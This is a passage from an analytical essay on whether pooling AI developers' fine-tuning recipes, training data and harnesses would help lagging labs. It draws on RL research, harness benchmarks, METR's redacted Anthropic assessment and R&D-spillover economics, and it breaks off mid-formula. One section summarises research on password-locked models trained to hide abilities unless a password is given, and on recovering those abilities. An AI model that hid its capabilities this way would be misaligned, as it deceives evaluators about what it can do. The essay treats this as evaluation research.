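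Developers fine-tune in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate worked examples of good answers, called demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a model can find strategies through reinforcement learning that no demonstration contained. But it has to come across them by chance in its own attempts.

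GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, shows why that matters. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If the model makes eight attempts and only two succeed, each earning a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training shifts the model towards the successes. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

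The same method can therefore help one developer much more than another. If the leader's model solves a task in 30% of its attempts, 94% of its groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. If the follower's model solves it in 1% of attempts, only 8% of its groups do, so the follower needs about twelve times as many attempts to get the same number of useful groups.

### Recipes, data and weights

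A pool could share a *recipe*, meaning the algorithm, its settings and the rule for scoring attempts. A recipe costs almost nothing to send but a lot to use. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, express the cost of reinforcement learning as an equivalent number of ordinary training tokens:

T ≈ 5/3 × N × r × L,

where N is the number of tasks, r the number of attempts at each and L the length of an attempt in tokens. Their models made six attempts of 2,048 tokens, so each task cost about as much as training on 20,000 tokens of text. By the same formula, an agent that makes eight attempts of 100,000 tokens at a programming job uses the equivalent of 1.3 million tokens on that one job. The expense also limits the research. According to Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable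 Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, it is why most studies use models of at most 32 billion parameters, which are far smaller than those of the near followers.

Developers can also share training data. Practice tasks with automatic checks save the recipient the work of writing them, but it still needs the computing power to run its model's attempts. Training on demonstrations takes much less computing power, because the model only has to imitate them.

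Anyone with enough chips can run fine-tuned weights without further training, but a leader that shared them would be giving away the whole model. It could instead share only the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, but those generally work only with the model they came from, so they would be useless to a follower with a different model.

### Recovering abilities that researchers hid

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid abilities in models so they could be sure that fine-tuning was uncovering an ability and not teaching one. The models are old now, but the design is still useful because the experimenters knew in advance which abilities the models had.

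Researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek and Mistral to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model from the Pythia family when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password, testing the models on programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions.

In experiments on models trained to hide abilities unless given a password, a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover the hidden performance. One demonstration often recovered most of it on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject also usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. The demonstrations for programming and mathematics came from OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked on DeepSeek's models, so this kind of data seems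 to carry over quite well between models.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained models on answers from the weaker Llama 7B, the models performed better than Llama but often far below their real ability, however many examples they saw. A leading developer that gave a pool its second-best demonstrations could therefore lead the other members to underestimate their own models.

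The researchers tried several kinds of reinforcement learning without demonstrations. In one, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on the best 64 answers, and repeated this fifty times. This recovered most of the model's hidden ability in programming and code criticism. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, which produced too few correct solutions to reinforce. Reinforcement learning achieved nothing when the starting model produced random text.

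These results describe the favorable case, in which the model already has the ability. A follower's model may not have it. The lock was also fairly shallow. In a test with tiny models, unlocking those that had learned to hide the ability from the start of training took two to four times as much data as unlocking those that had learned to hide it later.

### Rewards that worked on Qwen

The best-known evidence that a fine-tuning method may not carry over between models comes from *Spurious Rewards* by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct rewards with progressively worse ones. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

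| What earned a reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model had given most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards assigned by coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The same method mostly failed on Meta's Llama models and on OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Only correct rewards clearly improved the OLMo models.

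Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of working through problems by writing Python code, which it can't run. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. After training with any of the bad rewards, about 90% contained code. According to the later conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, even random rewards could cause this increase, because GRPO's limit on how far a single update can move the model favors whatever the model already does often.

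Other researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the bad rewards push the model to retrieve stored answers. Shao and colleagues found that on the 2025 AIME competition, whose questions are newer than the models, the substitutes for correct rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. However, Chen (2026) argues in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that bad rewards can help even when the model has not seen the test.

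Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also question the baseline, listing *Spurious Rewards* among several papers whose starting scores differ from those in official releases or standardized tests. If the starting score was too low, some of the gain was only the model learning to answer in the expected way. Shao and colleagues concede that this model is very sensitive to prompts and that even an irrelevant prompt can raise its starting score.

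Shao and colleagues tested two fine-tuning methods published by other groups: one trains on a single example, and the other on the model's own majority answers. Both worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did little for other models. Models that had already been through reinforcement learning improved very little with nearly every reward tested, and a near follower's current models have already had a great deal of this training.

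Some fine-tuning methods carry over between models. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a modified version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on base models (models before reinforcement learning) from two Chinese developers, MiniCPM and Qwen. On problems that ordinary GRPO solved some of the time, the modified version added about 12 points for MiniCPM and 11 for Qwen. On problems that ordinary GRPO never solved, it added about two. It also made the models' answers more than twice as long, so part of the gain may come from extra thinking that ordinary GRPO would have produced with more training.

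### What earlier training has to supply

Researchers can't tell from comparing Qwen and Llama which difference in their training matters, because neither company publishes all its data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch, which let them keep the reinforcement learning recipe fixed and change what the models had seen before it. The models were tiny, with 100 million parameters, and learned only program-generated arithmetic word problems.

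In one experiment, models trained on many arithmetic problems set in one kind of story, such as a zoo, and few or none set in another, such as a school, though the logic of the problems was the same. When the second kind made up none or 0.1% of the early training data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to it. At 1%, the same recipe worked, even on problems with twenty arithmetic steps, although the early examples of that story had only two. A developer close behind the leader that trains on most of the public web probably reaches that 1% in common subjects, but may not in specialized ones, where a leader has bought or commissioned data.

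The difficulty of the practice tasks also has to suit the model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue first trained models on problems of two to ten steps. Reinforcement learning on problems of eleven to fourteen steps then let the models solve more of the harder problems within 128 attempts, by up to 42 points. Practice on easier or much harder problems did not reliably produce this gain. The researchers advise choosing tasks that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and checking again as it improves. The tasks that work best for a leading developer's model would therefore often be too hard for a model that is far behind.

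Studies of larger models agree that a training recipe helps more when the model can already partly do the task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to snapshots of a model taken during its initial training. The early snapshots barely improved, even with correct rewards, but the later ones did. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), models had to notice when a familiar physics formula no longer applied. Training rarely taught a model to solve kinds of problem it had never solved before. Kim and colleagues, who found a similar pattern for harnesses, cite Noukhovitch, Ivison and colleagues (2026) for a "Matthew effect" in reinforcement learning, where the gains go mostly to tasks the model could already partly do. The same work found that allowing more attempts at hard problems reduces the effect, which again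 requires computing power.

Stronger models sometimes gain less from fine-tuning, though. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that an early version of a model, which solved about 30% of its practice attempts, gained 12 points on school mathematics. A later version practiced on harder problems but already solved 77% of its attempts, and it gained nothing. If a pool's tasks are easy for the leader and moderately hard for the follower, only the follower will learn much from them.

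A shared collection of tasks could help several lagging developers at once. In the physics study, Qwen3-8B and a similar-sized model from the French company Mistral tended to solve the same kinds of problem within 64 attempts (a rank correlation of 0.78). The right tasks can also make a failing training method work. *What Can You Do When You* (2025) describes a puzzle that a model never solved, so it never earned a reward. Several sophisticated training methods didn't help, but adding easier puzzles to the training set eventually enabled the model to solve the hard one.

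Hints are another remedy. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* has the model read the correct answer to a problem it can't solve and write itself a hint. With the hint, the model succeeds often enough to learn from the problem. The physics researchers similarly gave the model the right formula, collected its solutions, and trained it to produce them without the formula. This raised its score by 33 points (interval 21 to 46). For a weak model, a graded set of tasks with hints could therefore help more than a clever algorithm.

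A developer can also prepare its model with *mid-training*, a stage of training on more focused data between initial training and reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue cite work in which Llama models, after mid-training on structured reasoning, responded to reinforcement learning about as well as stronger Qwen models. So a method that fails on a follower's model may work after mid-training, but the follower needs the data and chips to do it.

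### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve or only makes it more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

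| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model's single-attempt success rate nearly tripled, but the share of problems it could solve at all fell. On a 30-question competition, the untrained Qwen solved 23 questions at least once, while the trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

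Several 2026 studies found the same thing in other ways. *What Broke & Why* reports that training raised the first-attempt score by about two points and lowered the best-of-64 score by about three. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that the base model, given 64 tries, could solve all 29 of the problems that training had apparently fixed. *What Outcome RL Buys* examined 26 cases in which a trained model solved a physics problem that the base model had got wrong. In all 26, the step that made the trained model's solution correct also appeared in the base model's other attempts.

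Wen and colleagues think that pass@k flatters the base model, because it can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. They used another AI model to check the reasoning as well as the answer, and by that standard a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also explain why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning gives the right answer, β the chance that faulty reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The average advantage of an attempt with correct reasoning is then

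(1 − p)(α − β) / σ,

which is positive whenever α is larger than β. If a model often gets the right answer by luck, or often slips after reasoning well, α and β are close together and the lesson is weak. Wen and colleagues accordingly say that many models need some supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which is one more way in which a recipe depends on the model that receives it.

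Lucky guesses don't fully explain what Yue and colleagues found. They read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with sound reasoning. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very hard.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue's results suggest that both camps are partly right. In their experiments, reinforcement learning improved only reliability on problems like those in the initial training, but it extended the model's reach on problems slightly beyond it. Similarly, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that practice on hard problems let a model solve more problems when given many attempts, while practice on easy ones let it solve fewer. NVIDIA reports lasting gains in both reliability and reach for a small model after more than 3,000 training steps, several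 times as many as Yue and colleagues used. Ordinary short runs on familiar mathematics seem to add mostly reliability, while longer runs on well-chosen tasks can probably add some reach.

### What a follower with a weaker base model could gain

If reinforcement learning mainly adds reliability, the follower's base model limits what a shared recipe can do, though the follower may be performing far below that limit. After 450 training steps, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 28% of the problems on a single attempt, while its base model could solve 69% within 256 attempts. A better recipe could make a follower's products much more dependable without enabling them to do any task they couldn't do before.

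A follower would gain much from a leader's fine-tuning recipe only if it were much better than the public ones. Yue and colleagues compared six published algorithms, and all of them raised single-attempt success from 10% to between 24% and 28%. One of the six, DAPO, needed three to six times as many samples per batch as the others, but it came fourth on the 821 test problems and led on MATH-500 by only 0.2 points. If a leader's private algorithm differs from the public ones as little as those differ from each other, a follower would gain only a few points from seeing it. Leaders may know much more about training agents on long tasks than these papers report, which would make their recipes more valuable.

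If reinforcement learning can also enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, a recipe could help a follower catch up on harder tasks, but the follower would need suitable practice tasks and enough chips for long runs. The leader could use the same recipe on even harder tasks. A follower short of chips would at least get most of the gain in reliability early in training. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, the first third of training produced four-fifths of the gain on new problems.

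None of these experiments applies the same recipe to both a leader's base model and a near follower's, so they can't show directly which developer would gain more. They do suggest that fine-tuning recipes are less portable than harnesses. Most of the tuned harnesses improved every model they were tried on, whereas some fine-tuning recipes did not improve models outside the family they were developed on.

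Training on demonstrations from a stronger model is the clearest exception to the limit that a base model sets. Yue and colleagues examined a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its much stronger R1 model, and it solved more problems than the base model however many attempts the two were given. The leader's worked solutions would therefore help a follower with a weaker base model more than the leader's training algorithm would. A leader has more reason to keep these solutions out of a pool than anything else it could share, although a rival can collect some of them by copying the outputs of the leader's public products.

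## What lagging developers could get without a joint project

The fifth premise is that lagging developers could not get the techniques without a joint project. If a joint project gives a lagging developer a technique in April that it would have learned in June anyway, from a paper or a new employee, the developer gets the technique only two months sooner.

Head starts like this may be getting more valuable. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. If a leader moves at twice its old pace, a three-month delay puts a follower as far behind as a six-month delay used to. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure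 nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### Published papers

Papers are free to read, and they sometimes describe a leading company's secret technique soon after the company starts using it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. About four months later, DeepSeek published a method that produced a comparable one. This is a single famous case, though, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how long they typically use a technique before a paper describes it. Some techniques may never be published.

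DeepSeek's technical report on a newer model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), is good evidence of how far a developer close behind the leaders can get with public methods. The company introduced no new training algorithm and fine-tuned the model in a standard order: supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation, in which a model makes its own attempts and "teacher" models guide it towards better ones. It attributes essentially all of its gains from fine-tuning to better practice tasks and better simulated environments, and judges that work on these currently improves models far more than work on algorithms does. If that is right, a joint project that shared a leader's training algorithm would not have given DeepSeek much.

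Other developers can learn from the same document how to build such tasks. For programming, an AI agent takes a public software project, or a recorded work session from DeepSeek's staff or partners, and checks that the program runs and that a test can verify changes to it. The agent then picks a starting point and designs a difficult task. A second agent sets up the environment, writes the tests and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several more agents attempt the task, and an inspector reads their attempts and looks for errors and loopholes. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes them and the task goes through inspection again.

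A developer that is far behind can read all this and still be unable to do it. DeepSeek ran millions of sandboxes (isolated computing environments in which agents work) at the same time. It fit more than 2,500 on one machine, but at that density a million sandboxes still need about 400 machines, not counting the chips that run the model. The staff and partner sessions are also private. Sharing finished tasks through a pool would therefore add more to what is already public than sharing another description of how to make them.

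### Open-source harnesses and rivals' tools

Harnesses are easier to get than training tasks. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex, anyone can install Anthropic's Claude Code, and several good harnesses come from independent open-source projects. DeepSeek tested V4.1 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks. It used eight harness configurations, including both leaders' products, and kept the model's settings and the tasks the same.

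| Harness | Maker | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | open source | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | DeepSeek | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | DeepSeek | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | DeepSeek | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | open source | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | OpenAI | 65.6% | 84.1% |
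| OpenCode | open source | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The two best harnesses on both tests are the simplest. Each gives the model a single tool, a command line, while the Standard mode of DeepSeek's own harness starts with 26 tools. DeepSeek could already use the leaders' public coding harnesses, and it did better with a free one. Newer versions of Claude Code made little difference to the DeepSWE score, which stayed between 68.4% and 69.8% across the four versions DeepSeek tried.

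DeepSeek had already trained V4.1 Flash by reinforcement learning inside several versions of Claude Code, and inside OpenCode, Pi and its own harness, so this test doesn't show how well an unprepared model performs in a rival's harness. The scores kept rising as DeepSeek used more computing power. Most of the experiments on portability test whether a harness suits a model that nobody adapted to it. A developer with enough chips can instead adapt the model to the harness, which requires a copy of the software but not the cooperation of its maker.

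The leaders may also have better harnesses that they don't sell. The results for Claude Code and Codex can't rule that out, and a private harness would probably matter least on general coding tests. On DeepSWE, V4.1 Flash in mini-SWE scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 (74.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (73.0%). But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes scientific work that requires expert knowledge, it scored 31.2%, against 51.8% for Opus 5 and 39.9% for Sol. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* warns that close benchmark scores don't mean the model matches the leaders on the hardest work.

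A joint project could help close that remaining gap if its members shared specialized tools like the chemistry harness that helped an earlier DeepSeek model. But DeepSeek made a large gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 without one. V4 Flash scored only 7.0%, and its successor, V4.1 Flash, scored 24 points higher through a new base model and more training.

### Hiring

A new employee can bring knowledge that isn't in any paper or code, such as which promising ideas failed. Hiring one can be very expensive. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In California, where the law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, an engineer may start at a rival within weeks. Trade-secret law still forbids taking code or documents, but the engineer can remember which approaches didn't work.

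Hiring moves know-how to whoever can pay for it, which often means the leaders. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's speedup. Developers just behind the leaders lose people as well as gain them. DeepSeek's author list for V4.1 Flash marks nine of several hundred researchers and engineers as having left the team. A developer far behind could use a pool of jointly developed techniques in place of hires it could never afford, but it would then have nobody on staff who had used them before.

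### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can also train its model on answers collected from a stronger one, and doing so on a small scale is cheap. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and other institutions trained Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips, and the model's score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%.

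Near followers may do it on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. Anthropic has an interest in making rivals look dependent on its work, but if its account is right, followers can learn from a new model faster than they likely could from a shared pool of techniques, because a committee would need more than a day to agree on what to share.

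Copying the outputs of leaders' models has limits that a pool could remove. Leaders prohibit it in their terms of service and can close accounts. They also usually hide or summarize their models' full reasoning, which is among the last things they would share, even in a pool. The outputs don't include practice environments or harness code either.

### Automatic harness search

A developer that can't obtain a harness can have an agent develop one. The ten rounds of Agentic Harness Engineering took about 32 hours. The developer doesn't always need a strong model for this, since small models wrote harness updates about as useful as those of much larger ones. Sharing the resulting lists of rules and instructions would save a competent follower days rather than months.

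Having a model search for a harness is a poorer substitute for a shared pool of techniques when the harness needs a lot of complex code. Qian and colleagues found that the quality of the model building such a harness matters a great deal, and on the ARC-AGI-3 games people have designed much better harnesses than models have found. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that tuning a harness on some tasks did not change the average score on others. A developer close behind the leaders but without engineers as good as theirs could gain a good deal from seeing one of the leaders' hand-built designs.

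Leaders can run the same kind of search with models that nobody else has. Brinsa notes that Anthropic can use a model internally while the public still has only the previous generation, and that some of these models are never released. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to leave some ideas untested when the coding alone would take a day or more, and that with AI help they now try far more. Lagging developers get part of this benefit by renting the leaders' public models. Pooled elicitation techniques would not give them the rest, because they would still lack the unreleased models.

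### What the leaders keep secret

So far, the comparison suggests that a pool would add little for a near follower that wants a general coding harness. The best reason to expect more is that the leaders' valuable know-how may not be public. A company has a motive to withhold a good elicitation technique, since it improves the company's products as well as its safety tests. Readers can't tell from published tests how much a company is withholding, because it can use ordinary methods in those tests and keep its best ones for paying customers.

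The hidden advantage seems small on routine coding, because Anthropic's own harness leads the best open one by only three points. Nobody has published a comparable figure for difficult specialized work.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show that a leading developer thinks its internal information would help others. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to redact any non-public information. METR reports that it could freely state its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

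*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it could examine: metrics on initial training and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, forecasts for a future model, and interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the table of what METR saw but could not describe publicly lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Neither description mentions elicitation techniques, so the redactions are not evidence that Anthropic has secret ones.

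Information of this kind could help a lagging rival even if it describes no technique. The rival might learn from an estimate of algorithmic progress which line of research had worked, and from details of a bottleneck where not to use its next thousand chips. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a similar reason for redacting the details, saying they could show other labs how to go faster, but he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can't check his claim either, and a company has commercial reasons to redact too much.

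A British parliamentary committee has been trying to see the full version. On December 4, 2026, White (2026) replied for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the material was "highly commercially sensitive" and that the company could not give the committee the unredacted document. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, answered the same day in a letter with the same title, which asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and said that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

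A company this reluctant to show such information to a parliament is unlikely to share it with Moonshot, or even with OpenAI. A pool may therefore be least likely to contain the know-how that followers can't get elsewhere. Members would much more readily contribute things that rivals could soon find for themselves.

### Absorptive capacity

Even a technique that arrives free of charge is useful only to a company that can use it. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called this ability *absorptive capacity*. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), they argued that a firm's research has two products, new knowledge and a better ability to learn from others. Their model can be written as

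K = M + γ(θR + T),

where K is the firm's total know-how, M comes from its own research, R is its rivals' research, and θ is the share of R that leaks out. T is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities. The fraction γ, between 0 and 1, is the firm's absorptive capacity, and it grows with M.

A pool raises θ. If R is 100 units and θ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 20 more units become available to everybody. A near follower with γ = 0.8 gains 16 of them, and a distant laggard with γ = 0.1 gains 2. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the firm furthest behind has the most to learn and may still learn little.

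Absorptive capacity depends on both the firm and how hard the knowledge is to use. Cohen and Levinthal expected a firm's own research to matter more when outside knowledge is complex or poorly matched to its needs. A developer needs almost no preparation to use a list of ten rules for fixing bugs, but to use a reinforcement learning recipe for long agent tasks, it needs staff who can tell whether a run failed because of a bad reward, a bad task or a software fault, and enough chips to run it again. In later work, Cohen and Levinthal added that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may find it very hard to return because it can no longer judge which new developments matter.

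A company can run a harness without understanding its code, but that doesn't guarantee a benefit. In tests by Ye and colleagues, Claude Code lowered Qwen3.5-9B's average score, and a developer without good tests of its own might not notice such a drop. Weak models did gain when someone rewrote instructions for them, but papers and open-source code don't provide that service. For developers far behind, a pool's main advantage over public sources could be this kind of help from other members, much more than access to secrets.

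AI may also be making absorptive capacity cheaper. Cohen and Levinthal's evidence came from American manufacturers in the 1970s, which had to employ people who understood a new process. A small AI company can now rent a leading developer's model to install a harness, read the logs and suggest fixes. Renting the model should raise γ for any company that can pay for it, but it won't supply chips or practice data. Nobody seems to have measured how far it closes the gap in expertise.

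### Why leaders might gain most from each other

The short forum post *A small observation about the AI arms race* gives an opposing argument. If the top companies publish little and guard their secrets well, they may have discovered different things, and combining their insights might let them train much more capable models than any one of them could alone. The post offers this as plausible, without evidence, and is more about training than elicitation, but the reasoning applies to both.

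By itself, though, the argument doesn't show that leaders gain more than a follower in the same pool. Suppose two leaders each know 50 techniques, 30 of them in common, so that together they know 70, and a follower knows 25 of those. If all three pool what they know, each leader learns 20 techniques and the follower learns 45. Counted this way, whoever starts with the fewest techniques always learns the most, even if the leaders' techniques overlap less. With only 10 in common, the leaders know 90 between them, and each learns 40 while the follower learns 65.

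Leaders gain more than the follower if the follower can't use most of what it receives. If it could use only a third of the 45 techniques, it would gain 15, while each leader would gain 20. A lack of computing power could easily limit the follower this much. Techniques can overlap, as the harness components did in the ablation by Lin, Liu and colleagues, so a company has to test which ones work together. Twenty new techniques form 190 pairs, and for training methods each test may require a run that uses a lot of computing power, which a leader can spare more easily than a follower short of chips.

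DeepSeek, a near follower, merged versions of V4.1 Flash that it had trained in different harnesses, to combine what each had learned, and used more than 40 teacher models in the last stage of training. A company that can do this could probably use a large share of a leader's techniques. A developer far behind could not, so the case that leaders would benefit most from a joint project is strongest when the only other members are far behind, or when the leaders exclude everyone else.

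The argument also depends on how different the leaders' secrets are. Their models score close together, which is consistent with shared methods or with different methods that work equally well. Staff who move between the companies make their knowledge more alike, even without publication. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it believes it knows something its rivals don't. Outsiders can't see whether OpenAI and Google have equally valuable knowledge that Anthropic lacks, and the companies could find out only by starting to share.

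## What economics says about spreading know-how from leaders to followers

If a pool helps lagging developers improve, the leaders face stronger competition, and customers may get better products at lower prices. But companies do research partly to get ahead of one another, and a company that must share what it learns has less reason to do the research. Economists have modeled this conflict since the 1980s, mostly with manufacturers in mind.

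### Joint research between equal firms

The usual starting point is a short article by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms make the same product. They first decide how much research to do and then how much to produce. Firm i's cost of making one unit is

A − xᵢ − βxⱼ,

where A is the cost without any research, xᵢ is the saving from the firm's own research and xⱼ is the saving its rival achieves for itself. The spillover β, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the rival's saving that reaches firm i free of charge. A saving of x costs γx²/2 in research, so each further saving is more expensive than the last. The product sells at a price of a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total output.

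For an AI developer, the unit could be a completed task. If an agent's success rate rises from 40% to 50%, the computing cost of each completed task falls by a fifth, provided the customer can spot failures and try again.

When each firm chooses its research alone, it aims for a saving of

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

When the two choose their research together to maximize their combined profit, but still compete for customers, each aims for

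x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

Firms that plan their research together do more of it than firms that plan separately when β, the share of a firm's savings from research that leaks to its rival, is above 0.5. A rival's research helps a firm through the leaked savings but hurts it by making the rival a tougher competitor. When β is above 0.5, the gain is larger than the harm, and only firms that plan together take this net benefit to each other into account.

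With a = 100, A = 50, b = 1 and γ = 2, the formulas give these results.

| Spillover β | Saving per firm, separate | Saving per firm, joint | Price, separate | Price, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.2 | 7.9 | 56.1 | 60.3 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 0.8 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 56.1 | 47.9 |
| 1.0 | 7.1 | 20.0 | 57.1 | 40.0 |

When firms plan their research together, customers do better if the firms keep competing on sales. If the firms also coordinated their output at β = 0.8, each would raise its saving to 18.9, but the price would be 58.0, higher than with no cooperation. At β = 1, full coordination would bring the price down to 50.0. That is lower than with no cooperation, because the firms do much more research, but customers would pay only 40.0 if the firms coordinated research alone.

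A pool would change β itself. In a published correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) note that spillovers are higher inside a cooperative group, and that β = 1 describes perfect communication and use of the results. If a pool raises β from 0.2 to 1 but each member still sets its own research budget, the saving from each firm's research drops from 13.2 to 7.1, because each firm would rather wait for the other's results. The price rises slightly, from 56.1 to 57.1. It falls to 40 only if the firms also decide together how much research to do. A pool that only requires members to share their findings may therefore reduce how much they discover. It would work better if members committed staff and computing power to a shared program.

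### When one firm is ahead

In this model, the two firms start with the same costs and use each other's results equally well. Anthropic and Moonshot differ in both respects, and Anthropic and a developer much further behind differ even more.

Suppose instead that a leader's unit cost is 30 and a follower's is 50, with the same demand as before. The leader earns 900 and the follower 100. If the leader's know-how cuts the follower's cost to 40, the follower gains 178, the leader loses 189 and customers gain 139. Society is better off, but the follower's gain is too small to cover the leader's loss, so no fee would leave both firms better off. If the know-how cut the follower's cost to 30, the follower would gain 444 and the leader would lose 356, so the two could agree on a fee. In this example, help that closes less than 60% of the cost gap lowers the firms' combined profit. Elicitation techniques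 leave the follower with its weaker base model, so they may often close less than that.

Studies of actual joint ventures fit this picture fairly well. Röller, Siebert and Tombak (2007), in *Why Firms Form (or do not Form) RJVS*, found in American data that firms of different sizes have disincentives to do research together, and that sharing costs is an important reason to join. In the model in Barba Navaretti (2002), a larger initial cost gap reduces the gain from sharing information and increases the gain from coordinating research. Data on European joint ventures showed the largest gains at intermediate gaps. A pool of leaders and near followers seems closer to an intermediate gap than a pool that includes distant laggards, though nobody can convert a cost gap between European manufacturers into months of lag in AI.

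### Level rivals and discouraged laggards

Firms in the 1988 model do research only once. In *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), they innovate repeatedly, and their effort depends on who is ahead. Each industry has two firms, either level or one step apart. If two level firms compete fiercely, neither earns much, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. A laggard earns nothing while it is behind and would earn little after catching up if competition is fierce, so it may well put less effort into innovation. Stronger competition therefore speeds up innovation in level industries and slows it down in uneven ones.

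The model also allows for free copying, which makes it useful for thinking about a pool. A follower catches up at a rate h even if it does no research. The rates at which the firms innovate through their own research are

level firm: n = √(h² + 2cπ) − h

laggard: √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n,

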